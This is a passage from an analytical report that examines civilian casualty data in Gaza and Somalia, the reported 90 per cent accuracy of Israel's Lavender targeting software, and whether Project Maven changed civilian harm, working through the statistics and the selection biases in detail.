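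That is far more fighters than the 8,900 on the army's list, which covered four more months. The army may have killed thousands of fighters it never identified. Or the list may be nearly complete and civilian men may have died at about 1.4 times the women's rate, which would put the civilian share of deaths at about 88 per cent. Evidence from a later period makes the second explanation plausible. *Human rights situation in the Occupied Palestinian Territory, including East Jerusalem* (2026), by the UN human rights office, counted 2,435 people whom the Israeli military killed as they tried to get food from May to October 2025, most of them young men and boys. The survey can't show which explanation is right, and its margin of error is wide.

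### Where people died, and with whom

Establishing who was killed means recording the age and sex of the dead and the place and circumstances of their deaths, as well as whether they were civilians. These details can show what kind of place an air force was hitting even if nobody knows whom it was aiming at.

Airwars' study covers 606 incidents that killed at least 5,139 civilians in Gaza between 7 and 31 October 2023. At least 1,900 were children and 1,213 were women. About nine in ten of the women and children died in residential buildings. Ninety-six per cent of the women died in an incident that also killed at least one child, compared with 68 per cent in the battle of Raqqa and about 75 per cent in Mosul.

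At least 88 per cent of the civilians died alongside a relative. On average, a named victim died with 14 family members, compared with eight in Israel's May 2021 campaign in Gaza. (The study's summary says 15, perhaps because it includes the victim.) This average is taken over victims, so large families count many times, and the typical family may have lost fewer people. If one family loses 20 people and ten families lose two each, the average loss is under four per family but 11 when averaged over victims.

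Airwars thinks the family deaths are partly due to relatives gathering in whichever building seemed safest. If so, a planner who relied on peacetime occupancy figures would have underestimated how many people a strike would kill.

The comparison with 2021 is more informative than the one with Mosul. Airwars found names for 90 per cent of the victims in Gaza but only 4 per cent in Mosul, where local sources often gave a number of dead without saying who they were. Among recorded deaths where the victim's likely age is known, children make up 36 per cent in Gaza and less than 9 per cent in Mosul. Part of that gap must come from poorer reporting in Mosul.

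Only 26 of the 606 incidents had public evidence that a militant also died. In the others, the strike may have missed its target, the intended target may have been elsewhere, there may have been no valid target, or a fighter may have died without anyone announcing it. The Israeli army could narrow down these possibilities, but OHCHR's *Six-month update report on the human rights situation in Gaza* (2024) says that by 25 April 2024 it had named only 75 targeted people it had killed.

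OHCHR found a similar pattern in the 8,119 deaths it had itself verified by 2 September 2024. Children (3,588) and women (2,036) together made up 69 per cent of them, and 7,607 of the deaths (94 per cent) occurred in residential buildings or similar housing. OHCHR also identified 484 families that had lost at least five members. In Israel's 2021 campaign, by contrast, men aged 20 to 39 made up 41 per cent of the deaths OHCHR verified.

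OHCHR links these findings to press reports that the army used AI systems to identify low-ranking fighters and preferred to attack them at home. One would expect this pattern if those reports are true, but also if the army was attacking tunnels or weapons stores under apartment blocks, or using large bombs on targets next door. An investigator would need to know the intended target of each strike to distinguish between these explanations.

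### How the choice of incidents distorts the pattern

Deaths are easier to document when a strike destroys a house than when a man dies alone on a road. Neighbours know who lived in the house and relatives post a list of names, but there may be no witnesses to the man's death.

Suppose 500 people die in homes and 500 elsewhere. Women and children are 70 per cent of those killed at home and 20 per cent of the others. A recorder verifies 80 per cent of the deaths at home and 10 per cent of the rest, which gives a sample of 400 deaths at home and 50 elsewhere, all recorded correctly. Deaths at home make up 89 per cent of this sample, compared with half of all deaths. Women and children make up 64 per cent of the sample, compared with 45 per cent of all the dead.

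OHCHR requires at least three independent sources for each death, which partly explains the high proportion of deaths in homes, according to a footnote in its 2024 report. Its spokeswoman nonetheless told the news agency AFP that the office believed its sample was representative of all the deaths (*Partial UN probe of Gaza war dead over 6 months*).

That was probably too confident. Women and girls were 46 per cent of the verified deaths in OHCHR's first report. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) combines hospital records, a survey of relatives and online obituaries for the period up to June 2024, and finds that 37 per cent of 29,271 named dead were female. By October 2025 OHCHR had verified 19,582 deaths, and the share of women and children had fallen from 69 to 60 per cent. The share was 54 per cent among the deaths added since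 the first report.

Some of this difference comes from timing. OHCHR could verify few deaths in northern Gaza after hospitals there collapsed on 10 November 2023, so its first sample probably overrepresents the early weeks. The ministry's list shows that those weeks were worse for children.

| Source | Deaths covered | Children's share |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry list, from Ayoub and colleagues | First 20 days | About 39% |
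| Airwars | First 25 days | At least 36% |
| OHCHR, first sample | Verified by September 2024 | 44% |
| OHCHR, later sample | Verified by October 2025 | 39% |
| Household survey | First 15 months | 30% |

The ministry figure is an estimate, because the published ages are in five-year bands. Airwars' share is close to the ministry's for almost the same dates, so its choice of incidents does not seem to have exaggerated the share of children. OHCHR's first figure is higher than both, which suggests that timing alone does not explain it. For the war as a whole, the household survey is the best guide to the proportions, because the interviewers asked about deaths wherever they happened.

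Airwars' data would be badly misleading as a measure of what share of the dead were civilians, because it excludes strikes that killed only militants. In the October incidents, Airwars found at least 5,139 civilian deaths and at most 60 militant deaths. Civilians therefore made up about 99 per cent of the dead in those incidents, but the exclusion means that this share can't be applied to the war as a whole.

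The size of an incident also affects whether it enters the record. Action on Armed Violence, a research charity that counts casualties from English-language news, warns that as a war grows, journalists may report only its most catastrophic strikes. Average deaths per recorded strike would then rise even if bombing had not become deadlier. But dividing the recorded deaths by all the strikes the army announced would make strikes look less deadly than they were.

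Missing information about age and sex causes a similar problem. OHCHR recorded 4,528 deaths in attacks on residential buildings between November 2024 and October 2025, "including 1,493 women and children". That is 33 per cent, less than half the share in its first sample. Strikes on homes may have been killing a much higher proportion of men than before, or the age and sex of many of the dead may not have been reported, in which case 33 per cent is a minimum.

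Totals are less affected by these problems than percentages are. If Airwars has correctly identified 1,900 dead children, at least 1,900 children died, even if it missed others. Comparisons with earlier wars are strongest when they use lists that don't depend on which strikes were easy to investigate. Ayoub and colleagues compiled figures from the Israeli rights group B'Tselem and the ministry, which show that women and girls were 15 per cent of the people killed in Gaza in 2008–09, 22 per cent in 2014, 25 per cent in 2021 and 43 per cent in the first 20 days of the war in 2023.

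## Reading the accuracy figure reported for Lavender

The journalist Yuval Abraham (2024) gave the first public account of Lavender in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 and Local Call. It included an accuracy figure of 90 per cent. This figure describes only how well the software labelled people, and it comes from a check of a few hundred names. It does not mean that nine in ten of the people killed were militants, though a reader could easily take it that way.

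### The account of six officers

Abraham interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. They said that in earlier wars the army bombed militants in their family homes only if they were senior commanders, but that after the Hamas attack of October 2023 it extended this to every member of the group's military wing. Israel had not routinely tracked junior members, and building a case against each one by hand took officers a long time.

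Lavender sped this up by learning the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then rating almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how closely they matched. According to the NZ Herald, people scored higher if they shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changed their address and phone number. Four of the officers told Abraham that Lavender had flagged about 37,000 people, most of them junior.

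About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people the software had flagged. They judged that it was right about roughly 90 per cent of them. The army then let officers act on the software's output without examining the underlying intelligence. A senior officer, B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, just long enough to confirm that it was a man. The army believed that the groups' military wings had no women, so a woman's voice meant a mistake. This check could not catch a man flagged by mistake.

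Other programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", tracked suspects and alerted an officer when one came home. The officers said the army attacked people at home partly because they were easier to find there. Three officers said the army used only unguided bombs against junior suspects, to save the expensive ones. This made junior suspects in tower blocks safer, because killing them would have taken an expensive bomb that can destroy a single floor. If a junior suspect lived in a building with only a few floors, the army could bring down the whole building.

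These officers also reported that the army allowed 15 to 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior suspect and over 100 in a strike on a senior commander. B. recalled that the limit for junior suspects fell from 15 to five after the first week. This made attacks very difficult, he said, because officers could not bomb a house if the whole family was home. Commanders later raised the limit again.

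### Later testimony

*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley et al., 2024), a New York Times investigation, is based on broader evidence. The reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who had helped to vet, approve or strike targets, and reviewed dozens of military records. They described an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 that let mid-ranking officers risk the lives of up to 20 civilians in each strike, even when the targets were the lowest-ranking fighters. In earlier wars in Gaza, the limit had rarely reached ten. In November the army halved the limit for strikes on low-ranked militants who posed no imminent threat.

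Accounts of the human checks vary, and not all match the 20 seconds B. described. Three officers told the Times that in some units a listing in Lavender was enough to confirm that someone was a militant. In other units, officers confirmed a man only if they overheard him talking about his role in Hamas's military wing. People who spoke to the Washington Post said that vetting a target took from three minutes to five hours.

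At 20 seconds each, checking 37,000 people takes about 206 hours of work, or 41 minutes if split among the roughly 300 soldiers at the army's target centre. At five hours each, the same soldiers would need about seven weeks of 12-hour days with no other work. An army in a hurry had a strong reason to shorten the checks, though this doesn't establish how often it did.

*'NAZA'* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) introduces a documentary based on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. The title is Hebrew military shorthand for collateral damage. The film's directors, Abraham and Szor, conclude that the mass killing of civilians was intentional rather than a by-product of fighting Hamas. One officer told them that in hundreds of cases he approved a strike knowing that a family was going about its normal life.

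Screen Daily reports that the film refers to a 15 per cent error rate that the army considered acceptable. Abraham told the magazine that mistakes were not the issue, because the army had killed most of the civilian victims knowingly.

Another interviewee said that there was once an approval for 500, though he didn't know how many people had died. The 500 in the Times investigation was a limit on how many civilians all strikes together could endanger in one day, so neither figure corroborates the other. Commanders ordered that limit on 8 October 2023 and dropped it two days later.

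### Replies from the army and its defenders

The Israeli army rejects most of this. It describes Lavender as only a database, and in 2024 it told the Guardian that it used no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by "Col. Yoav", who ran the data science and AI centre of Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit. He described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said that his staff ranked the results and set a threshold. +972 obtained a recording and the slides, so this evidence does not depend on a confidential source. He stressed that people made the decisions, as the army still maintains. But he was describing the system's use in May 2021, so the lecture can't show how carefully officers checked its output in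 the later war.

In a more detailed reply to the Times, the IDF (2025) said it was unaware of anyone treating a Lavender listing as confirmation, which would break its rules, and that it could not investigate claims from unidentified people. It also denied giving officers sweeping authority to endanger 20 civilians in each strike, saying that its thresholds only set who may approve a strike.

Both sides may be describing the same threshold. In practice, a rule about who decides becomes a standing permission if the officer doesn't weigh each case, and several of Abraham's sources said that officers didn't. (Whether such a limit is lawful is a separate question.)

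The army's denial about commanders is narrowly worded. It said it had never authorised an attack that "only sought to eliminate a single Hamas commander" and was expected to endanger more than 100 people. It acknowledged striking senior figures who were with other militants at important military sites, despite the possibility of multiple casualties. The denial might therefore not cover a strike aimed at both a commander and the tunnel beneath him.

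The army's statement about the film is broader. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) quotes the army as saying that it never planned, approved or carried out a strike expected to kill 500 civilians "or anything close to that number". The army also said that most interviewees knew only the early intelligence stages and were guessing about approval.

Grobman (2026), in *NAZA’s allegation of a system*, develops this criticism by arguing that twenty-four people can truthfully describe what they saw on their screens without knowing what commanders and lawyers weighed elsewhere. He also argues that an expected death toll covers only one side of the proportionality judgement, because it leaves out the target's importance. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* adds that armies estimate collateral damage to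 limit it, and that Abraham's own 2024 article described strikes as "subject to an examination of collateral damage".

These objections are fair against the film's claim about intent but weaker against the evidence about procedure, because an officer can reliably report how long he spent on a file. The Guardian, which produced the film, also disputes that the interviewees saw only the early stages. It says that some took part in final approval and that it checked their testimony against leaked classified documents, according to i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA* (2026).

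| Claim | Basis | Army's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender flagged up to 37,000 people | Four anonymous officers (Abraham) | Lavender is not a list of approved targets |
| It was right about 90% of a sample | Anonymous officers (Abraham) | It uses no AI to identify militants |
| In some cases a listing was enough | Anonymous officers, in three news investigations | Unaware of any case, which would break its rules |
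| Officers could risk 15 or 20 civilians for a junior suspect | Anonymous officers, and an order that the Times verified with officers who knew its content | Thresholds set the level of approval, and each strike needs its own assessment |
| Over 100 for a commander | Anonymous officers (Abraham and the Times) | Never for a strike aimed only at one commander |
| An approval for 500 | One anonymous interviewee in NAZA | Never, or anything close |

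Three news investigations may not be three independent confirmations, because the same anonymous people may have spoken to more than one. The 20-civilian order has the firmest support, while the 90 per cent figure depends on people whom only +972 and its partners can question.

The army could settle part of this question by publishing how often officers overrode the software, but i24NEWS says it has not. If officers rejected about one suggestion in ten, they were finding errors at roughly the same rate as the sample check. If they rejected one in a thousand, either the software had become far more accurate or officers were missing most of its mistakes.

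### How many people 10 per cent is

The army's staff checked a sample of people the software had flagged, so they measured the false discovery rate, which is the share of flagged people who were flagged wrongly. Accuracy of 90 per cent here means a false discovery rate of 10 per cent, and 10 per cent of 37,000 is 3,700 people.

That number is imprecise. If the sample was 300 people and 30 of them were misidentified, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 6.6 to 13.4 per cent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. A sample of 800 with the same error rate would narrow the range to roughly 2,900 to 4,500.

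The estimate also assumes that the sample represents all 37,000. It may not, because officers changed the threshold. B. said that when officers ran out of targets they attacked people with lower scores, and that 37,000 was the peak. Lowering the threshold adds people who look less like known militants, so errors should become more common. Suppose the army took its sample when the list had 20,000 names, 2,000 of them wrong. It then lowers the threshold and adds 17,000 names, 30 per cent of them (5,100) wrong. The full list now has 7,100 errors, a false discovery rate of 19 per cent, but officers still believe it is 90 per cent accurate.

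None of these figures measures how many people were killed. The army attacked only some of the people on the list, and the officers disagree about how many. B. said they "took out thousands of people". Another officer, E., said that mass bombing of junior suspects stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save bombs. If E. is right, many of these strikes came before the sample check, and the 90 per cent figure may not describe them.

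#### The same errors as a false positive rate

The 3,700 errors can also produce a much smaller percentage, the false positive rate, which is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by the number who should not be flagged. The calculation here assumes that Gaza had 2.2 million people and that 48,000 of them were militants, roughly the number of names in the army's intelligence database.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
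|---|---|---|---|
| Militants | 33,300 | 14,700 | 48,000 |
| Everyone else | 3,700 | 2,148,300 | 2,152,000 |
| **All residents** | **37,000** | **2,163,000** | **2,200,000** |

Dividing 3,700 by 2,152,000 gives a false positive rate of about 0.17 per cent. A spokesman could truthfully say that the software did not flag 99.8 per cent of civilians, or that it classified 99.2 per cent of all residents correctly. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a system that flagged nobody would classify 97.8 per cent of residents correctly.

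The population in the denominator includes infants and elderly women, whom the software was unlikely to flag. If about 550,000 residents are men of fighting age and everyone wrongly flagged is among them, the false positive rate for civilian men is about 0.74 per cent, or one in 136.

The false discovery rate is the relevant figure for someone on the list or living with someone on it, and it depends heavily on how common militants are. In a different territory of 2.2 million people with only 1,000 militants, software that found the same share of militants (69 per cent) and had the same false positive rate would flag about 690 militants and 3,800 other people. More than four in five of those flagged would not be militants. An army therefore can't assume that a system's 90 per cent accuracy in one place will hold in another.

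### What counted as a correct label

Abraham describes the sample result in two ways. In one passage, the software is 90 per cent accurate at identifying an "affiliation with Hamas". In another, the remaining 10 per cent are not members of Hamas's military wing. These are different tests, because Hamas ran Gaza's government and its affiliates included police officers and office workers who had never fought.

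A source who had worked with the data science team said that the term "Hamas operative" was used loosely in Lavender's training data, which included civil defence workers. Software trained on these examples would look for similar people. If the staff who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have marked such people as correct. If 30 of the 270 "correct" names in a sample of 300 were police or civil defence workers, a strict definition would raise the number of errors in the sample from 30 to 60 and double the estimated number of errors on the whole list to 7,400.

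The bias could also go the other way. If the checkers marked a name as wrong whenever they could not confirm membership, some of the 3,700 were militants.

The checkers presumably relied on much of the same intelligence as the software, including phone records. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. If the records still tied the phone to the militant, the checker could make the same mistake as the software. A proper test would need evidence that the software had not used, such as captured membership lists.

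A correct label does not ensure that a bomb kills the intended man. The phone must also belong to him, and he must still be in the house when the bomb lands. If the label is correct 90 per cent of the time, the phone belongs to the labelled man in 90 per cent of those cases, and he is still in the house in 80 per cent of the remaining cases, the strike kills the intended militant about 65 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8). Abraham's sources and the Times both describe failures at the last step. The Times reports that in November 2023 the air force bombed a house seven hours after officers had last located a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad. He had left, and the strike killed two women.

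Checks after each strike could have revealed the real error rate. Abraham's sources said that the army stopped doing them for strikes on junior suspects to save time, so officers often didn't know whether they had killed the target. The army replies that it assesses the results of its strikes and has reviewed hundreds of incidents. It has also said that the war involved tens of thousands of targeting missions, so these reviews cover a few per cent of them at most.

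### What accuracy leaves out

Most of the civilians who die in strikes on homes were never on a target list, so an accuracy figure does not cover them.

Suppose an army bombs the homes of 1,000 people flagged by its software, and each strike kills the flagged person and five bystanders. At a 10 per cent error rate, 100 of the flagged people are civilians. With the 5,000 bystanders, that makes 5,100 civilian deaths, and misidentification directly accounts for only about 2 per cent of these deaths.

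The army then improves the software and halves the error rate. The number of lives this saves depends on what the army does with the 50 strikes it now knows would be mistaken.

| Scenario | Strikes | Wrongly identified | Bystanders | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% error | 1,000 | 100 | 5,000 | 5,100 |
| 5% error, other suspects struck instead | 1,000 | 50 | 5,000 | 5,050 |
| 5% error, mistaken strikes cancelled | 950 | 50 | 4,750 | 4,800 |
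| 10% error, four bystanders per strike | 1,000 | 100 | 4,000 | 4,100 |

If the army attacks 50 other suspects instead, it saves 50 civilians, because the new strikes kill as many bystanders as the old ones would have. If it cancels the mistaken strikes, it saves 300. Reducing bystander deaths from five to four per strike saves 1,000 without improving identification.

The testimony suggests that, early in the war, the army would have struck other suspects. One officer, C., said that if a strike fell through, the officers moved straight to the next target, because there were always thousands more. Another said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped.

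With no identification errors whatsoever, 1,000 such strikes would still kill 5,000 civilians and 1,000 militants, a civilian share of 83 per cent. (The match with the estimate from the army's database is a coincidence, since the five bystanders are an assumption.)

#### Estimating who is in the house

The number of bystanders killed depends partly on the allowance, and B.'s recollection that a limit of five stopped many attacks suggests that it mattered a great deal. But an allowance limits only the deaths that officers expect, so how well it protects people depends on how accurate their estimates are.

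The Times found that officers routinely used a simple model to estimate how many people were in a building. The army divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone signals to estimate what share of each sector's residents had stayed. Officers then assumed that people had left each building at the same rate as the rest of its sector. If ten people had lived in a house before the war and half the sector's residents had left, officers would estimate that five people remained in the house.

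Suppose 12 people lived in a house before the war and three-quarters of the neighbourhood has fled. The estimate is three people, which is within even the stricter limit of five. But if the family stayed and took in eight displaced relatives, the house holds 20. Phone and power cuts would make the estimate even worse, because people whose phones are off look like people who have left. Two American officials told the Times that senior US special operations officers had warned the Israelis from November 2023 that the model's assessments were catastrophically imprecise.

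The IDF calls this picture partial and says its methods have had high accuracy rates, but its 2025 reply gives no figures. It says it also used visual surveillance and timed strikes to reduce harm when it could. It accepts that officers lacked the time or resources for certain measures in some phases of the war, but does not consider this a violation of the law.

Defenders of AI have a good argument that it can reduce the harm from a strike. Matías Rott, a cyber intelligence expert quoted in The Jerusalem Post, says software can help planners choose a weapon and a direction of attack so that the blast reaches an open space instead of the building next door. If planners can also use it to learn that 20 people are in a house, not three, it could save far more lives than a better list of suspects would, provided commanders then call off the strike.

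### Software compared with human analysts

Whether 90 per cent is a good result also depends on how well analysts would have done by hand, and Abraham's sources gave no error rate for that. B. thought the software might be better, and said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. Two people told the Washington Post that in an internal audit of a different tool, used for language processing, the software was less accurate than a human officer would have been, but the newspaper gave no percentages.

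In February 2024 Bloomberg reported that Maven, the American system, correctly identified a tank about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow, compared with about 84 per cent for human analysts in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, so these figures are no guide to how well Maven worked in Iran in 2026.

Bloomberg's figures also shouldn't be compared with Lavender's 90 per cent. Each appears to be the share of tanks correctly recognised, so the nearest equivalent in the Gaza example is the 69 per cent of militants whom Lavender found. Overlooking four tanks in ten may not harm any civilians. Civilians are in danger when a system mistakes a bus for a tank, and a detection rate doesn't measure how often that happens.

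## Testing whether an AI system changed civilian harm

To find out whether an AI system changed civilian harm, an investigator has to compare the harm that occurred with the harm that would have occurred without it. Nobody can observe what would have occurred, so the investigator must estimate it from other strikes. The hard part is finding strikes that are similar enough.

### Ways to make the comparison

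The simplest design compares the same force before and after it adopts a tool. Suppose an air force kills 40 civilians in the year before and 100 in the year after. The tool caused the whole increase of 60 only if nothing else that affects harm changed. An investigator needs the date when staff began to use the tool (which may be months after the contract), counts made the same way for both years, and the dates of any changes in the rules or the fighting. Monthly figures are much better than yearly ones, because a tool first used in July can't have caused a rise that began in March.

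Comparing the force with a second one that never had the tool makes the estimate more credible. Suppose the second force's strikes killed 50 civilians in the first year and 100 in the second. If deaths from the first force's strikes would also have doubled without the tool, from 40 to 80, then the tool accounts for 20 of the 100 deaths in the second year, instead of 60. Researchers call this a difference-in-differences design. It assumes that the two forces would otherwise have followed the same trend, which is more plausible if they did so in earlier years. The investigator needs comparable records from both forces and confirmation that the second never had the tool.

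If an army gives an AI targeting tool to one unit after another, investigators can compare the units that have it with those still waiting. This helps separate the tool's effect, which should appear in each unit as the tool arrives, from the effect of a new rule for the whole war, which applies to every unit at once. The test is strongest if the army chooses the order at random. If it equips the units in the heaviest fighting first, the tool may look more harmful than it is. Investigators need the date each unit started using the tool and its monthly record of strikes and civilian harm.

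With detailed records, an investigator can also pair each strike that used the tool with one that didn't but had the same kind of target, time of day, weapon, population density and rules of engagement. The records must show what the software did in each strike, since finding a target is very different from displaying it on a map. Matching can show whether assisted strikes were more dangerous than similar unassisted ones, but it doesn't count deaths from any extra strikes the tool made possible. It also requires strikes made without the tool, and according to Hudson, Maven supported almost all the American strikes in Iran.

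### Somalia before and after Maven

The United States has spent years attacking the Islamist group al-Shabaab in Somalia with drones and special forces. The journalist Katrina Manson reported that Maven's image-recognition software reached Baledogle, a base there used by American special forces, in December 2017. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compares Airwars' records for Somalia from the two years on either side of that date. Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), gives the counts.

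| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.39 |
| Civilian deaths (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.16 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.32 |
| Civilian harm rate | About 1 in 7 | Over 1 in 5 | About 1.4 |

The 3.16-fold rise in deaths is the product of a 2.39-fold rise in strikes and a 1.32-fold rise in deaths per strike. The share of the additional deaths attributed to the extra strikes depends on which death rate is used. At the old rate, 153 strikes would have killed 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, or 65 per cent. At the new rate, the original 64 strikes would have killed 33, so the extra strikes account for 46 of the 54, or 85 per cent. Logarithms avoid this choice because they turn the product into a sum. The logarithm of 2.39 is 76 per cent of the logarithm of 3.16, so by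 this measure about three-quarters of the rise came from the extra strikes.

The remaining quarter came from a higher civilian harm rate. About nine of the 64 strikes before (one in seven) harmed civilians, compared with about 31 of the 153 after (one in five). Deaths per harmful strike were 2.8 before and roughly 2.5 after, so harmful strikes had not become deadlier on average.

With so few harmful strikes, the increase in the harm rate could be due to chance. If the underlying rate had not changed, a gap this large would appear about a quarter of the time. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 17. These data therefore don't establish that strikes became more dangerous, and a modest improvement remains possible.

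One or two incidents can also shift the totals. Defense One's *The Hidden Damage of Trump's Secret War in Somalia* (2019) describes a drone strike on the village of Illimey in early December 2017 that allegedly killed five civilians, just as Maven was arriving. Moving this strike across the cut-off would change the rise in deaths per strike from 32 per cent to 5 per cent if Airwars' data place it in the later period, or to 72 per cent if they place it in the earlier one.

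Death counts also depend on the standard of evidence. When Airwars took over the Somalia records from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, it raised the minimum number of civilians probably killed since 2007 from 10 to 71, partly by paying more attention to ground operations. Airwars' later page *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 for almost 19 years, counting only incidents it graded "fair" or "confirmed". Shabibi's two minimums add up to 104 in four years. Unless Airwars has since revised its records, Shabibi's analysis must include incidents with weaker evidence. If those incidents were more common in one period, the comparison between the two periods would be misleading.

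Some strikes may not have been American. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that several forces operate in Somalia and that researchers risk blaming the United States for other countries' attacks. Airwars' director, Emily Tripp, defends its broad criteria as necessary. Somali governments have in the past passed off covert American strikes as someone else's, so stricter criteria would miss some American strikes.

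The increase in strikes is better supported, because other counts show it too. Amnesty International counted 14 strikes in 2016, at least 35 in 2017 and at least 47 in 2018, according to the Mail & Guardian. US Africa Command, which runs the campaign, counted 63 in 2019. Together, these counts give 49 strikes in 2016 and 2017 and 110 in 2018 and 2019, 2.2 times as many.

### The rule change of 2017

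In 2017, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, American forces had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and came to rely more on private contractors. Such changes would probably lead to more strikes and riskier ones, which critics also expect from Maven.

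Timing helps to separate the effect of the declaration from that of Maven. Inquirer News' *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate* reports Amnesty's finding that strikes surged in April 2017, just after the declaration and eight months before Maven.

| Period | Rules | Maven | Strikes | Strikes per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Stricter | No | 14 | 1.2 |
| April to December 2017 | Loosened | From December | 34 | 3.8 |
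| 2018 | Loosened | Yes | 47 | 3.9 |
| 2019 | Loosened | Yes | 63 | 5.3 |

The monthly rate tripled when the rules changed and barely moved in Maven's first full year. It rose in 2019, but Amnesty counted 24 strikes in January and February alone. That leaves about 39 for the other ten months, or 3.9 a month again. (The 2019 total is Africa Command's, so the subtraction is approximate.)

Civilian deaths may also have risen before Maven arrived. In August 2017, a joint American and Somali raid on the village of Bariire killed ten civilians, according to Defense One. If Airwars' 25 deaths include these ten, at least 40 per cent of the deaths in the "before" total came after the rule change.

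Critics could reply that Maven kept the tempo high. Without it, analysts might have run short of targets in 2018, and the strike rate would have fallen. The article notes that a programme meant to find more targets faster would be expected to lead to more strikes. Both causes could also have contributed, with the new rules permitting more strikes and the software supplying more targets. Testing this would require records of how staff found each target, not just monthly totals.

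The rules for strikes also changed during the earlier period. The War Horse, an American news site on military affairs, reports that the Obama administration widened the grounds for strikes in 2016, to protect American and African troops. Crews still had to confirm the target's identity and make sure bystanders would be safe.

More recent strikes support the view that the rules governing strikes drive their frequency. DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia* that Trump again lifted restrictions on strikes outside declared war zones after returning to office in 2025. That year the command made 124 strikes, more than under Presidents Bush, Obama and Biden combined. Biden's four years must therefore have averaged fewer than 31 strikes a year, even though Maven had by then existed for years. Changes of president and policy, unlike Maven's arrival,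 can explain a fall followed by a record.

A better test would compare Somalia with a country where the rules loosened at the same time but Maven was absent. Iraq and Syria are unsuitable because Manson reports that Maven reached those wars in December 2017 too. Parts of Yemen also became an area of active hostilities in 2017, so Yemen might work. A researcher would first need to know whether and when American forces used Maven there.

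Shabibi's headline gets the order of events right, and the article acknowledges that other factors contributed. But someone who saw only the headline could easily conclude that AI caused the deaths, that each strike became much deadlier, or that the finding covers the whole US military. The Somali data fit much better with the article's narrower claim that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or improved accuracy.

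### Which strikes used the software

The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so the article calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

Suppose Maven assisted 30 of the 153 later strikes. It might have halved deaths per strike in those 30, to 0.2, while looser rules raised the average for the other 123 to 0.59. Or the other 123 might have stayed at the old average of 0.39 while the 30 assisted strikes killed about one civilian each. Both cases give a total of 79 deaths, but Maven would have reduced deaths in the first and increased them in the second. Only someone who knew which 30 strikes Maven assisted could tell which had happened.

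Official casualty figures don't help show whether Maven changed civilian harm. By early 2020, Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties in over a decade, a woman and a child killed in April 2018, according to The Intercept (2020). An analyst relying on that record would count no deaths before Maven and two after. But internal documents show that the command had tracked seven reports of attacks that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians in the first half of 2019 alone. An account in Sahan Journal confirms that the 2018 strike took place under the loosened rules. The strike also came after Maven's arrival, so a before-and-after count cannot attribute the two deaths to either Maven or the rules.

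Even when a military has said publicly that a strike used AI, it may not confirm this later. In February 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, told Bloomberg that Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets for American strikes in Iraq. The strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student whom Airwars later identified. The Independent's *'We want to use it for everything'* (2026) reports that when asked about AI's role, the command said it "did not know".

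The software's role is clearer in one earlier attack. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two farm labourers died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. The military rejected his claim of civilian harm. The commander would probably not have ordered that attack at that moment without the detection, which is good evidence that the software contributed to the deaths. But one case does not show how often this happens or how often the software prevented a mistake.

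Maven's early accuracy doesn't show whether it changed civilian harm either. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* quotes the article as saying that the first models had a detection accuracy below 30 per cent, a figure that Bot Mutiny says applied to new terrain. Somalia was more familiar, because Maven's developers had first trained the models on drone footage from there. Poor detection could have led crews to attack the wrong people or to ignore the software.

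### Drones and crewed aircraft in Afghanistan

A study of armed drones, an earlier technology, shows what investigators can learn from classified records. Supporters expected drones to spare civilians because their crews could watch a target for hours before firing a guided weapon. In May 2013, President Obama said that conventional air power was "far less precise than drones", according to Truthdig's *Drones Far Deadlier to Civilians Than Conventional Aircraft*.

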